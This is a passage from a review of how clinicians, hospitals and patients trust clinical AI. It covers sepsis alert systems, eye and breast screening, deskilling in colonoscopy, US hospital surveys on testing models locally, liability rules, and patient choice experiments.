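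A click on an alert also doesn't show what the clinician did next. A nurse might close the box, check the patient and never return to the screen. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed Epic's alerts when the alert conflicted with their own assessment, colleagues were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, they were not on the patient's main team, or the box interrupted something urgent. They also had to leave the alert to review the patient's details. Only the first reason involves disagreement with the model, so a low response rate is a poor measure of distrust.

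A high response rate can also be a misleading measure of trust. Johnson reported that after the switch to eCART, nurses completed a screening or recorded their level of concern for over 90% of patients with raised scores. But Yale was also tracking whether they did so. The nurses may have trusted eCART more, or they may have responded because they knew they were being tracked.

Epic has since replaced the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Version 1 did worse at every site. These results look better partly because the study left out patients who developed sepsis within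 an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Some hospitals do not test the model on their own patients, although Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital do so.

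The improvement creates a new problem for calibrating trust. A doctor who spent four years learning to ignore version 1 of the sepsis alert had good evidence for doing so. If the alert looks the same after the hospital moves to version 2, that evidence is out of date, and continuing to ignore the alert becomes under-reliance. By Epic's count, 95 health care organizations were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 still had the original. A doctor who changes jobs could therefore encounter both versions, and ought to trust them differently.

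### Why the three systems differ

Clinicians used TREWS and Sepsis Watch, which clinicians had helped to design, but ignored Epic's alerts, which a distant company had built. The systems differ in nearly every way that could matter, so who designed them may not explain the contrast. Mirugwe calls design with clinicians a major contributing factor in TREWS's success, but accepts that the contrast has no single cause.

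| | Sepsis Watch | TREWS | Epic model, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Duke's own patients | Three hospitals | Three unnamed health organizations |
| Type of warning | A phone call from a nurse | An alert in the record, with a page for evaluating the patient | A pop-up in Houston; other hospitals chose their own form |
| Timing | Up to four hours before predicted sepsis | Delayed until an organ showed signs of failing | Whenever the score passed the hospital's threshold |
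| Support for staff | One-to-one training and a monthly committee | Training sessions with the developers | Varied by hospital |
| What researchers recorded | Opinions and working practices | Opinions, responses to alerts, and deaths | Mainly accuracy, and some response rates |

The response rates in the last row are the hardest to compare. Nobody has published a comparable rate for Sepsis Watch, and the other two measure different things: the 89% for TREWS counts evaluations that clinicians entered, while the 13% at Yale counts acknowledgments. Even if the measures matched, differences in accuracy alone might explain the gap. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, while about 8% of Epic's alerts in Houston were followed by sepsis within six hours. A nurse who responded to alerts according to their accuracy would respond to TREWS more often, even if no clinician had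 ever met its developers.

Researchers could separate these causes by holding one constant. A health system could run the same model everywhere and randomly assign some hospitals to phone calls and others to pop-ups. Or it could keep the pop-up and change the model, as the four sites in Wong's study did when they moved to version 2. That study measured accuracy and the number of alerts, but it did not compare how often staff responded before and after the switch, which would have shown how quickly clinicians adjust to a better model.

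### Cameras, lighting and internet connections

Sepsis models use data that hospitals already collect. Other systems need someone to produce the data first, and the conditions under which they produce it can determine whether clinicians get any advice to trust.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) examines the use of a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the pictures, and the software graded them within minutes. Patients had previously waited weeks for a specialist. The software rejected pictures that were too dark or blurred to grade reliably.

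In the first six months, the AI system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Darkness helps the pupil open wide enough for a good photograph, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

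The main difficulty was that one image in five produced no advice. An experiment that measured whether these nurses followed the AI's advice would have missed this. The nurses' reluctance was also reasonable, because they doubted the software's grades less than the value of sending a patient on a long journey when the room had been too bright for a usable image.

Poor images can also produce wrong advice when the software does grade them. Mirugwe cites a similar system that detected 87% of cases in validation but between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India. At worst, it correctly cleared only 14% of healthy patients in those clinics. Part of the gap arose because the clinics' cameras took lower-quality pictures than the cameras in the validation study. A nurse who had read about the validation would have had good reason to trust the system more than its performance in the clinics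 justified.

### Reliance written into the procedure

In all these systems, a clinician can still decide what to do with each piece of advice, but in a Swedish trial of breast screening, the program had made part of that decision in advance.

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. In a comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

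*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without producing more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

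The trial randomly assigned women to the two procedures, so it provides much stronger evidence about outcomes than the TREWS or San Diego studies. But it tested the procedure as a whole, so the gain might come from the marks on the images, from the score making radiologists look harder at risky cases, or from radiologists having fewer mammograms to read. The trial also doesn't show how far any radiologist trusted the AI.

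For most of the women screened, the radiologist's trust in the AI hardly matters. Even if the radiologist distrusts the software and ignores every score and mark, the program still relies on the AI whenever a low score means that no second radiologist will look. If the AI underrates a cancer and the first reader misses it, the mistake results from the screening program's rule, and better-calibrated trust on the radiologist's part could not add a second reader.

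In the eye-tracking experiment, English readers caught far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. Some radiologists in the Swedish trial may have been misled in the same way, but in ordinary screening such errors were evidently too rare to outweigh the cancers that the AI helped to find. That balance depends on the AI and the population screened, so a program that bought a weaker model could not assume the same result.

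### Skill after routine use

Several clinicians who used TREWS worried that relying on such systems would erode their abilities. One had already seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and "stop assessing". Losing these abilities would undermine the usual safeguard against a faulty AI, which is a clinician who can notice the fault.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without AI, and the researchers looked only at those. Before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%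 of 795 patients. Afterward, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers suggest that the doctors had become less attentive without the AI's prompts. If so, this is a harm of reliance that no measure of agreement or switching would detect, since it appears only when the advice is absent.

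But the patients before and after were different people, and nobody randomized them. Perhaps those who had a colonoscopy without AI in 2022 were less likely to have adenomas. The centers were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. A fall within a few months is surprisingly fast for a skill built over thousands of procedures, so a lapse of attention fits better than a loss of ability. The difference matters because attention might return within days of switching the AI off, while a lost skill would need retraining.

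A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for a year, then have all of them examine similar patients without it. Until someone does that, loss of skill is a serious possibility supported by one suggestive study. Such a loss may matter less where the AI is always available and clearly better than the doctor, and more where the system goes down or, like TREWS, leaves the final judgment to the clinician.

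### Whether the accepted advice was right

Hospitals record a great deal about their AI systems, but rarely in a form that shows whether clinicians relied on them well. Interviews can reveal clinicians' reasons, such as the Duke nurses' fear of phoning too early, and practices that no designer planned. But interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and a clinician who has been accepting wrong advice may not know it. Usage records cover every alert and do not depend on memory, but they do not show why a clinician clicked. Outcome data show whether patients did better, which matters most, but patients can do well despite many wrong decisions or do badly for reasons unrelated to the AI.

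To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers need to link each response to an independent judgment of whether the advice was correct. The TREWS figures rely on clinicians' own judgment, and they confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Over-reliance would have led them to confirm some false alarms, raising this figure and making TREWS look more accurate. Likewise, some of the roughly 17,400 unconfirmed alerts may have concerned patients who did have sepsis.

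Sepsis makes this especially hard because experts reviewing the same chart often disagree about the diagnosis. Kamran, Ostermayer and Wong used three different definitions of sepsis, or variants of the same one, and all judged the model without checking how clinicians responded to individual alerts. The review of a language model at Kenyan clinics is a rare exception because it traced harmful recommendations into patients' final notes.

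A hospital could do something similar with a sepsis alert at modest cost. It could draw 200 alerts that staff accepted and 200 that they dismissed, remove the staff's responses, and have two doctors judge from each chart whether the patient had sepsis and whether anyone had already begun treating it. If 30 of the dismissed alerts were correct and early enough to help, the hospital would have found under-reliance. It should also review some patients who never triggered an alert, because the system records no response when a nurse is wrongly reassured by the absence of an alert.

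## Surveys of hospitals that buy, test and oversee AI

Reviewing a sample of alerts shows a hospital how well its staff use a model. The hospital also needs to know whether the model works on its own patients, preferably before any nurse sees an alert. Testing a model on a hospital's own patient data is called *local evaluation*. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has asked US hospitals whether they do it.

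### How a hospital tests a model

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 inpatient stays a year is considering a sepsis model. The vendor says the model catches 80% of sepsis cases and that 20% of its alerts are correct.

The hospital first has to define sepsis and decide which scores to count. It should count only scores from before anyone suspected sepsis, because including later scores made Epic's first model look better than it was.

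Next, the hospital runs the model on local records without showing staff the alerts, because they would act on them. It can use last year's records or run the model live in the background, as Duke did. If a nurse responded to a correct alert by getting the patient early antibiotics, the patient might never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert would count as false. In this invented hospital, 500 patients had sepsis last year. At the vendor's threshold, the model catches 300 of them (60%) and raises 1,600 false alarms.

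The hospital then compares accuracy across groups of patients. Of the 500 patients with sepsis, 100 also have chronic lung disease. The model catches 40% of those 100, compared with 65% of the other 400. Small hospitals may not have enough cases for this step. If a hospital had only 20 such patients and the model caught 12, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. A health system can pool records from all its hospitals, but the pooled figure may hide a failure at one of them.

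After that, the hospital sets the alert threshold.

| Threshold | Sepsis cases caught, of 500 | Patients flagged in a year | Flagged patients who have sepsis | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than the vendor's | 200 (40%) | 900 | 22% | 2 or 3 |
| The vendor's | 300 (60%) | 1,900 | 16% | 5 |
| Lower than the vendor's | 400 (80%) | 4,000 | 10% | 11 |

Staff would have to handle about twice as many alerts to catch the promised 80% of cases. The test cannot show whether that is worthwhile, because that depends on how many nurses are on duty and how much harm a missed case does.

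Finally, the hospital keeps monitoring the model for change. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals test each update against criteria set in advance and be able to restore the old version. Monitoring a live model is harder than the first test because staff now respond to the alerts. If the share of correct alerts falls, the model may have become less accurate, or staff may be treating patients before they meet the definition of sepsis.

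### How many hospitals test their models

The association sends its questionnaire to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks them to have the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology fill it in. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. In 2023, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which include older statistical formulas as well as machine learning. Of the hospitals that used them, 79% had models from the company that supplied their record software. Only 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one group of patients.

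Hospitals were more likely to test if they belonged to a larger health system, had high operating margins or had developed their own models. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to test than those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing.

In the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, Nong says that many better-funded hospitals design models for their own patients and test them in-house, while hospitals with less money buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. If so, testing is most common where it is least urgent, because a model trained on a hospital's own records is less likely to fail there than one trained elsewhere. The survey cannot separate the effect of money from that of expertise, since staff who can build a model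 can usually test one too.

ASTP/ONC, a US government office for health technology, compared the 2023 and 2024 surveys in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). It reported that the share of hospitals with predictive AI in their health record software rose from 66% to 71%. The table covers the hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Type of test | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Only some or few models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
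|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Nong and colleagues' figures of 61% and 44% are close to those in the first column, so they too seem to have counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

The 2024 figures imply that only about 3% of hospitals had tested none of their models for accuracy. Another 15% did not know. That is worrying because the survey was meant to be answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. If that person cannot find out whether a model has been tested, a nurse is unlikely to be able to.

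The improvement in 2024 was also uneven, and independent hospitals did not share in it. The share of hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in larger systems but went from 44% to 41% among independent ones. That gap grew from 22 to 35 percentage points, and the gap in testing for bias grew from 16 to 31. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, so their small decline in accuracy testing could be due to chance.

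*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in 2024, 47% of hospitals that used predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of their models, while 33% did no check that widely. In the latter group, 28% were already using generative AI, such as chatbots and software that drafts clinical notes.

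Generative AI has since spread quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. The 69% is not comparable with the 71% for 2024, because it also counts models that run outside the record software. The paper gives no testing rates for 2025, although the questionnaire asked about testing both kinds of AI. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) gives "usefulness of generated text" as an example of accuracy for generative AI. That is a weak standard, because a doctor may find a discharge summary useful without noticing that it lists the wrong dose.

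### One answer for a whole hospital

The surveys are the best evidence on how common local evaluation is, but one official, usually the chief information officer, answers for each hospital. In 2024, 55% of hospitals named a senior executive, such as the chief information officer, among those accountable for evaluating models, so many respondents may have been reporting on their own work.

The questions ask about testing with data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes even if only another hospital in its system ran the test. This may explain part of the gap between system members and independent hospitals. A test elsewhere in the system is better than none, but the right threshold can differ between hospitals, as it did for Epic's second model.

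The answers also don't show how thorough a test was. A hospital that tried a model on 50 charts and one that ran it silently for three months could both report that they had evaluated it. In UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), 92% of health systems said they evaluated AI from outside vendors before using it. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to informal checks, and only 44% had a dedicated place to run tests. The survey covered just over two dozen leaders, and UPMC promotes its own testing platform, but the range of methods is believable.

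Large chains may distort the totals. In 2023, 85% of for-profit hospitals said they tested all or most models for accuracy, and 85% said they tested for bias. Both figures were 83% in 2024. The share of for-profit hospitals reporting models they had developed themselves fell from 83% to 43% in a single year. It is more likely that a few chains gave one answer for all their hospitals and then changed it than that so many hospitals abandoned their own models that quickly. If so, the 2,000 or so hospitals in the survey provide far fewer than 2,000 independent observations, just as nurses at the same hospital are not independent of one another.

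About half of hospitals did not respond to the survey, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that these were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers give more weight to the small and rural hospitals that did respond, but this weighting cannot correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had nothing good to report. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% between 2023 and 2024. These hospitals would have difficulty asking the developers how the models were trained.

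In 2024, 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported having a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one accountable party. ASTP/ONC compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a bank's models. Those groups have separate jobs, but the hospital survey only counted how many groups were accountable. A hospital with four accountable groups could check a model four times, or not at all if each group assumed that another had done it. To find out which happens, researchers would have to read committee minutes and ask when a committee last rejected a model or switched one off.

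None of these surveys measured how clinicians used the models or what happened to patients, so they cannot show that clinicians at hospitals with more testing have better-calibrated trust. Still, it would be surprising if testing made no difference.

### The chain of delegated trust

A nurse can't test a model on 10,000 records, so she has to trust that someone else has. Usually she assumes the hospital checked the model before installing it. The hospital may assume the vendor did, and the vendor may cite a regulator's clearance. This delegation is reasonable as long as someone in the chain has done the check the nurse needs.

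The vendor may have tested the model on patients at other hospitals, and the regulator, if it reviewed the product at all, may have judged whether it was fit for its stated use in general. *From scanner to scalpel*, a 2026 paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes this as a gap between authorizing a product and knowing that it is ready for a particular clinic. In many health systems, individual organizations are responsible for the decisions that would close the gap. The hospital can therefore end up relying on the regulator's approval while the regulator relies on the hospital to test the model locally.

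Skipping a local evaluation can affect a clinician's trust. Suppose the invented hospital's AI committee approved the model based on the vendor's figures, without a local evaluation, and a trainer told the nurses that it catches 80% of sepsis cases. One night a man with chronic lung disease comes in with a cough. The nurse knows from experience that about 10 in 100 patients like him have sepsis, and the model gives no alert for him.

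If the model caught 80% of cases, it would flag 8 of those 10 patients and raise false alarms for about 15 of the other 90. Of the 77 patients without an alert, 2 would have sepsis, or about 3%, so the nurse reasonably feels reassured. But the model catches only 40% of cases in patients with lung disease. If the rate of false alarms is the same, 81 patients get no alert and 6 of them have sepsis. The man's risk is therefore about 7%, nearly three times what the nurse thinks.

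Her confidence fits the evidence the hospital gave her but not the model's performance, so she is badly calibrated even though her reasoning is sound. A course on automation bias would not tell her about the 40%, and explaining each alert would not help with a patient who triggers no alert. An experiment might class her response as over-reliance, although the remedy was a test that the committee should have ordered months earlier.

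Test results need to reach the people who use the tools, not just the committee. The 2025 questionnaire asks what share of AI tools have development and testing information that users can see. The answers could show whether evidence reaches the nurses who need it, but Richwine and colleagues do not report them. Another survey suggests that clinicians know little about how their employers oversee AI. Only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organizations were handling it, according to a report by the publisher Wolters Kluwer cited in a Healthcare Dive article on hospital certification.

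### Who has to check

The most detailed advice to US hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, an independent hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and looked for bias, and whether they would validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. Hospitals should then keep monitoring the tool, more frequently when it influences clinical decisions. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the guidance is likely to shape future accreditation.

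The Joint Commission followed it with a voluntary certification in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that it certifies organizations, not individual AI products. Certification shows that a hospital has procedures for overseeing AI, but not that its sepsis model works. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, was the first to be certified. The process took three weeks, although Hackensack had already used its own AI rules for four years. Because hospitals apply by choice and pay a fee, the program will probably attract those that already test their models, and the independent hospitals that do the least testing may be the last to apply.

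England also leaves much of the checking to local organizations. In a written answer to Parliament headed *NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, the health minister Baroness Merron (2026) said that local National Health Service organizations are responsible for monitoring AI after its introduction, within national rules. The government had made no single central assessment of how well these organizations support clinicians in monitoring AI. In another answer, Merron said that a national commission is advising the UK's medical products regulator on new rules for AI, including surveillance of products already in use.

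The law is often unclear about who is liable when nobody has checked an AI system. WHO/Europe, the European office of the World Health Organization, reported in November 2025 that only 8% of countries in its region had liability standards for AI in health. That is about four of 50 countries, going by the figures in UN News (2025). UN News also reported that nearly all member states thought clear liability rules for manufacturers, hospitals and users would help them adopt AI. Countries without such standards still have ordinary law on negligence and faulty products, but courts and insurers have to work out how it applies to AI. The UK government has asked NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, to study that question, according to a written answer published by the UK Parliament.

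A hospital can settle some of this in its contract with the vendor. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to discuss, before buying a tool, who will monitor it, and to make sure those people hear about updates. In the earlier example of the faulty sepsis update, the contract could have required the vendor to notify the emergency department as well as IT, and to leave the old version running until the hospital had repeated its test. A large health system may be able to insist on those terms, but a small independent hospital that also depends on the vendor for its patient records has less power to, and may have nobody available to repeat the test.

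## Surveys and choice experiments with patients

Patients bear the risk when clinical AI is wrong, but they usually cannot judge the software and may not know that anyone used it. A nurse who sees sepsis alerts every night can learn how often they are right, while a patient may visit an emergency department only once in ten years. In the interview study *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three eye doctors who had used AI at work said that their patients were unaware of it because it ran in the background.

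Patients have little chance to learn from experience how much to trust clinical AI. They have to go by what they can see or have heard about, such as the doctor's manner, the hospital's reputation or a regulator's approval. Surveys can show which of these matter to patients, but not whether the AI deserves their trust.

### Trust in hospitals and in companies

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,039 US adults. Respondents rated, on a four-point scale, how true it was that their health care system would use AI responsibly and that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. On responsible use, 65.8% chose one of the two lowest answers, and 57.7% did so on protection from harm.

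People with high general trust in the health care system had 4.3 times the odds of expecting it to use AI responsibly. For example, if 20% of people with low general trust expected responsible use, about 52% of those with high trust would. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 34% lower odds of expecting responsible use and 43% lower odds of expecting protection from harm. Knowledge of AI made no clear difference, though the survey measured it with only one true-or-false question.

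Many respondents' answers may therefore have reflected their views of hospitals more than their views of AI. Respondents' general trust in the health care system averaged only 5.4 out of 12. Nong and Platt did not ask the same question about another technology, so we can't tell how much of the distrust was specific to AI.

Some of this distrust may have been justified, since many US hospitals did not report testing most of their predictive models on local data that year. Few patients would have known that, but patients who have been treated unfairly by hospital staff have some reason to doubt that the hospital will check its software for bias.

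Other surveys do link knowledge of AI to favorable views. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 77% of the 211 patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 49% of all 13,542 respondents. But people who already like AI are probably more likely to read about it and to call themselves experts, so these results are weak evidence that educating patients would raise their trust. Higher trust would also be an improvement only if the hospital's AI were trustworthy.

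Patients in a Norwegian survey distinguished much more sharply between public health care providers and companies. For *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) invited 1,204 people who had undergone nerve or brain tests at Oslo University Hospital to take a survey, and 129 (11%) answered. When asked whom they trusted to store and use their health data securely, lawfully and ethically for training AI, 86% said they trusted public health care providers, 72% universities and research institutes, 23% private health care providers, and 11% industry or commercial suppliers.

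The question was about data, so the answers do not show whether these patients would expect a company's model to be accurate. The answers still matter for hospitals, because Dunker and colleagues think useful clinical AI is unlikely to reach patients without industry's help. A Norwegian who accepts AI because a public hospital offers it may be depending on a company they would not trust directly.

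### Choosing between imagined visits

If researchers ask patients whether accuracy, regulation and a doctor's involvement matter, most will say yes to all three. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) instead asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imagined clinic visits. Participants were told to imagine they had a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at the clinic would photograph the rash, and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, picked one from each pair and rated how much they would trust the diagnosis in both, producing 36,000 ratings.

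The researchers randomly varied six features: how well the AI performed, what data it had learned from, whether a clinician was present, whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the AI, whether the Mayo Clinic had certified it, and whether the local hospital had certified it. The Mayo Clinic, a famous US medical center, represented a national testing laboratory.

The results are *average marginal component effects*. Each is the average change in the chance that someone chooses a visit when one feature changes and the others vary at random. A clinician's presence raised that chance by 0.184, or 18.4 percentage points. People had to choose one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. They therefore chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

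| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
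| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

Ratings of trust followed nearly the same pattern. Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but this depends on the range of performance they offered. The 32.5-point difference is between an AI worse than a general practitioner and one better than a specialist. The difference between an AI as good as a general practitioner and one better than a specialist is only 13.4 points, less than the effect of having a clinician there.

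*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning in its review of 27 studies that used choices of this kind. In one study, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis varied by only half an hour, so accuracy was bound to look more important. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 uses of AI reviewed.

These numbers compare preferences, not safety. Nobody in the experiment had a rash diagnosed, so a larger effect for a clinician than for FDA approval does not mean that clinicians prevent more mistakes than the FDA. Local certification had the smallest effect of the three forms of oversight, even though a local test is the one that can show whether a model works on the hospital's own patients. People may have recognized the other two names, or they may have suspected that a hospital would approve any model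 it had already bought.

The experiment may also understate how much certification matters to patients. Participants already knew how well the AI performed, and some visits combined FDA approval with an AI worse than a general practitioner. Real patients rarely know how well an AI performs, so a certificate may be the only evidence they have.

People rated an AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy patients about the same as an AI whose training data they knew nothing about. They preferred an AI trained on a representative sample, so they evidently cared about the data, and they may have assumed it was unrepresentative when they were told nothing about it.

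### Judging a doctor who uses AI

Patients usually deal with the doctor rather than the software. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. One randomly assigned group saw no mention of AI, while the other three read that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment, respectively.

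| Average rating out of 5 | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

The differences are fairly small, but every mention of AI lowered every rating. Even mentioning AI for administration made doctors seem less competent, although such AI need not affect diagnosis. People may have been reacting to the idea of AI more than to any particular risk. They may also have wondered why a doctor would advertise office software. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include an advertisement for another technology.

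People who judge a doctor from an advertisement know nothing else about that doctor. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, by contrast, focus group participants generally said that AI would not change their opinion of their own doctor, and some said they would think better of a doctor who kept up with new tools. Long relationships with their doctors contributed to this trust. A family doctor with regular patients may therefore lose less trust by mentioning AI than an emergency doctor whom the patient has never met.

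Lower trust does not always make people less willing to follow advice. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) asked 1,185 US adults about six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, or a doctor with a risk calculator, a simple formula that uses facts such as age and smoking. People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least, but the odds that they would follow the advice were only slightly lower for the doctor with AI than for the doctor alone. When they had to choose one approach, the largest group preferred the doctor with the calculator.

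The survey's wording may have encouraged this preference. Participants read that risk calculators "can easily explain" their predictions, whereas AI "cannot always explain the rules it used".

### The reassurance of a clinician

A clinician's presence reassures patients whether or not the clinician can catch the AI's errors. In the rash experiment, having a clinician present added about as much to a visit's appeal as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one. This preference would make sense if the clinician corrected most of a poor AI's mistakes, but clinicians in experiments often follow wrong advice. The description of the visit mentioned only that a clinician would be present, not that they would check the diagnosis.

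Suppose one clinic's AI misdiagnoses 20 of every 100 rashes, and a clinician corrects 5 of those mistakes. Another clinic has no clinician but a better AI, which misdiagnoses only 10. Patients would get 15 wrong diagnoses at the first clinic and 10 at the second. If they knew only which clinic had a clinician, most would probably choose the first. Bracic and colleagues add that a strong preference for clinicians limits what AI can do in places with too few clinicians.

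Patients may want a clinician for other good reasons, such as having someone to answer questions. In Norway, 65% of patients worried that they would be unable to speak to a doctor when they needed to, while only 26% worried that AI was still worse than a doctor. The share who worried that staff would rely too much on AI was also 65%, so many patients evidently understand that a clinician may not check its output independently.

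Patients' trust can also depend on whether they see the doctor think independently. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the eye images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, with 570 people, the gap was similar when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but it disappeared when the doctor assessed the images first.

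Having doctors assess a case before they consult the AI seems to be an easy way to preserve patients' trust. But experiments with clinicians have not shown that this order is more accurate for every use, so a hospital that adopted it to reassure patients would still need to check how it affects diagnoses.

Patients may even discourage the independent judgment they want from clinicians. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine a scan for lung cancer. In three of the four versions, the radiologist found a low risk and recommended another scan in six months. Agreement with this recommendation averaged 4.57 out of 6 when the radiologist worked alone and 4.55 when an AI agreed. It fell to 4.01 when the AI had found a higher risk and recommended immediate further tests, and participants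 also rated that radiologist lower as a doctor. In the fourth version, the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI did, and neither agreement nor the radiologist's rating fell.

This reaction is understandable, because an AI's warning is a reason for concern and participants did not know how accurate the AI was. But a clinician who checks an AI must be willing to overrule false alarms. A radiologist who expects patients to resent this may order a test despite thinking it unnecessary, and the patient would then get little benefit from the radiologist's judgment.

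### Telling patients about AI

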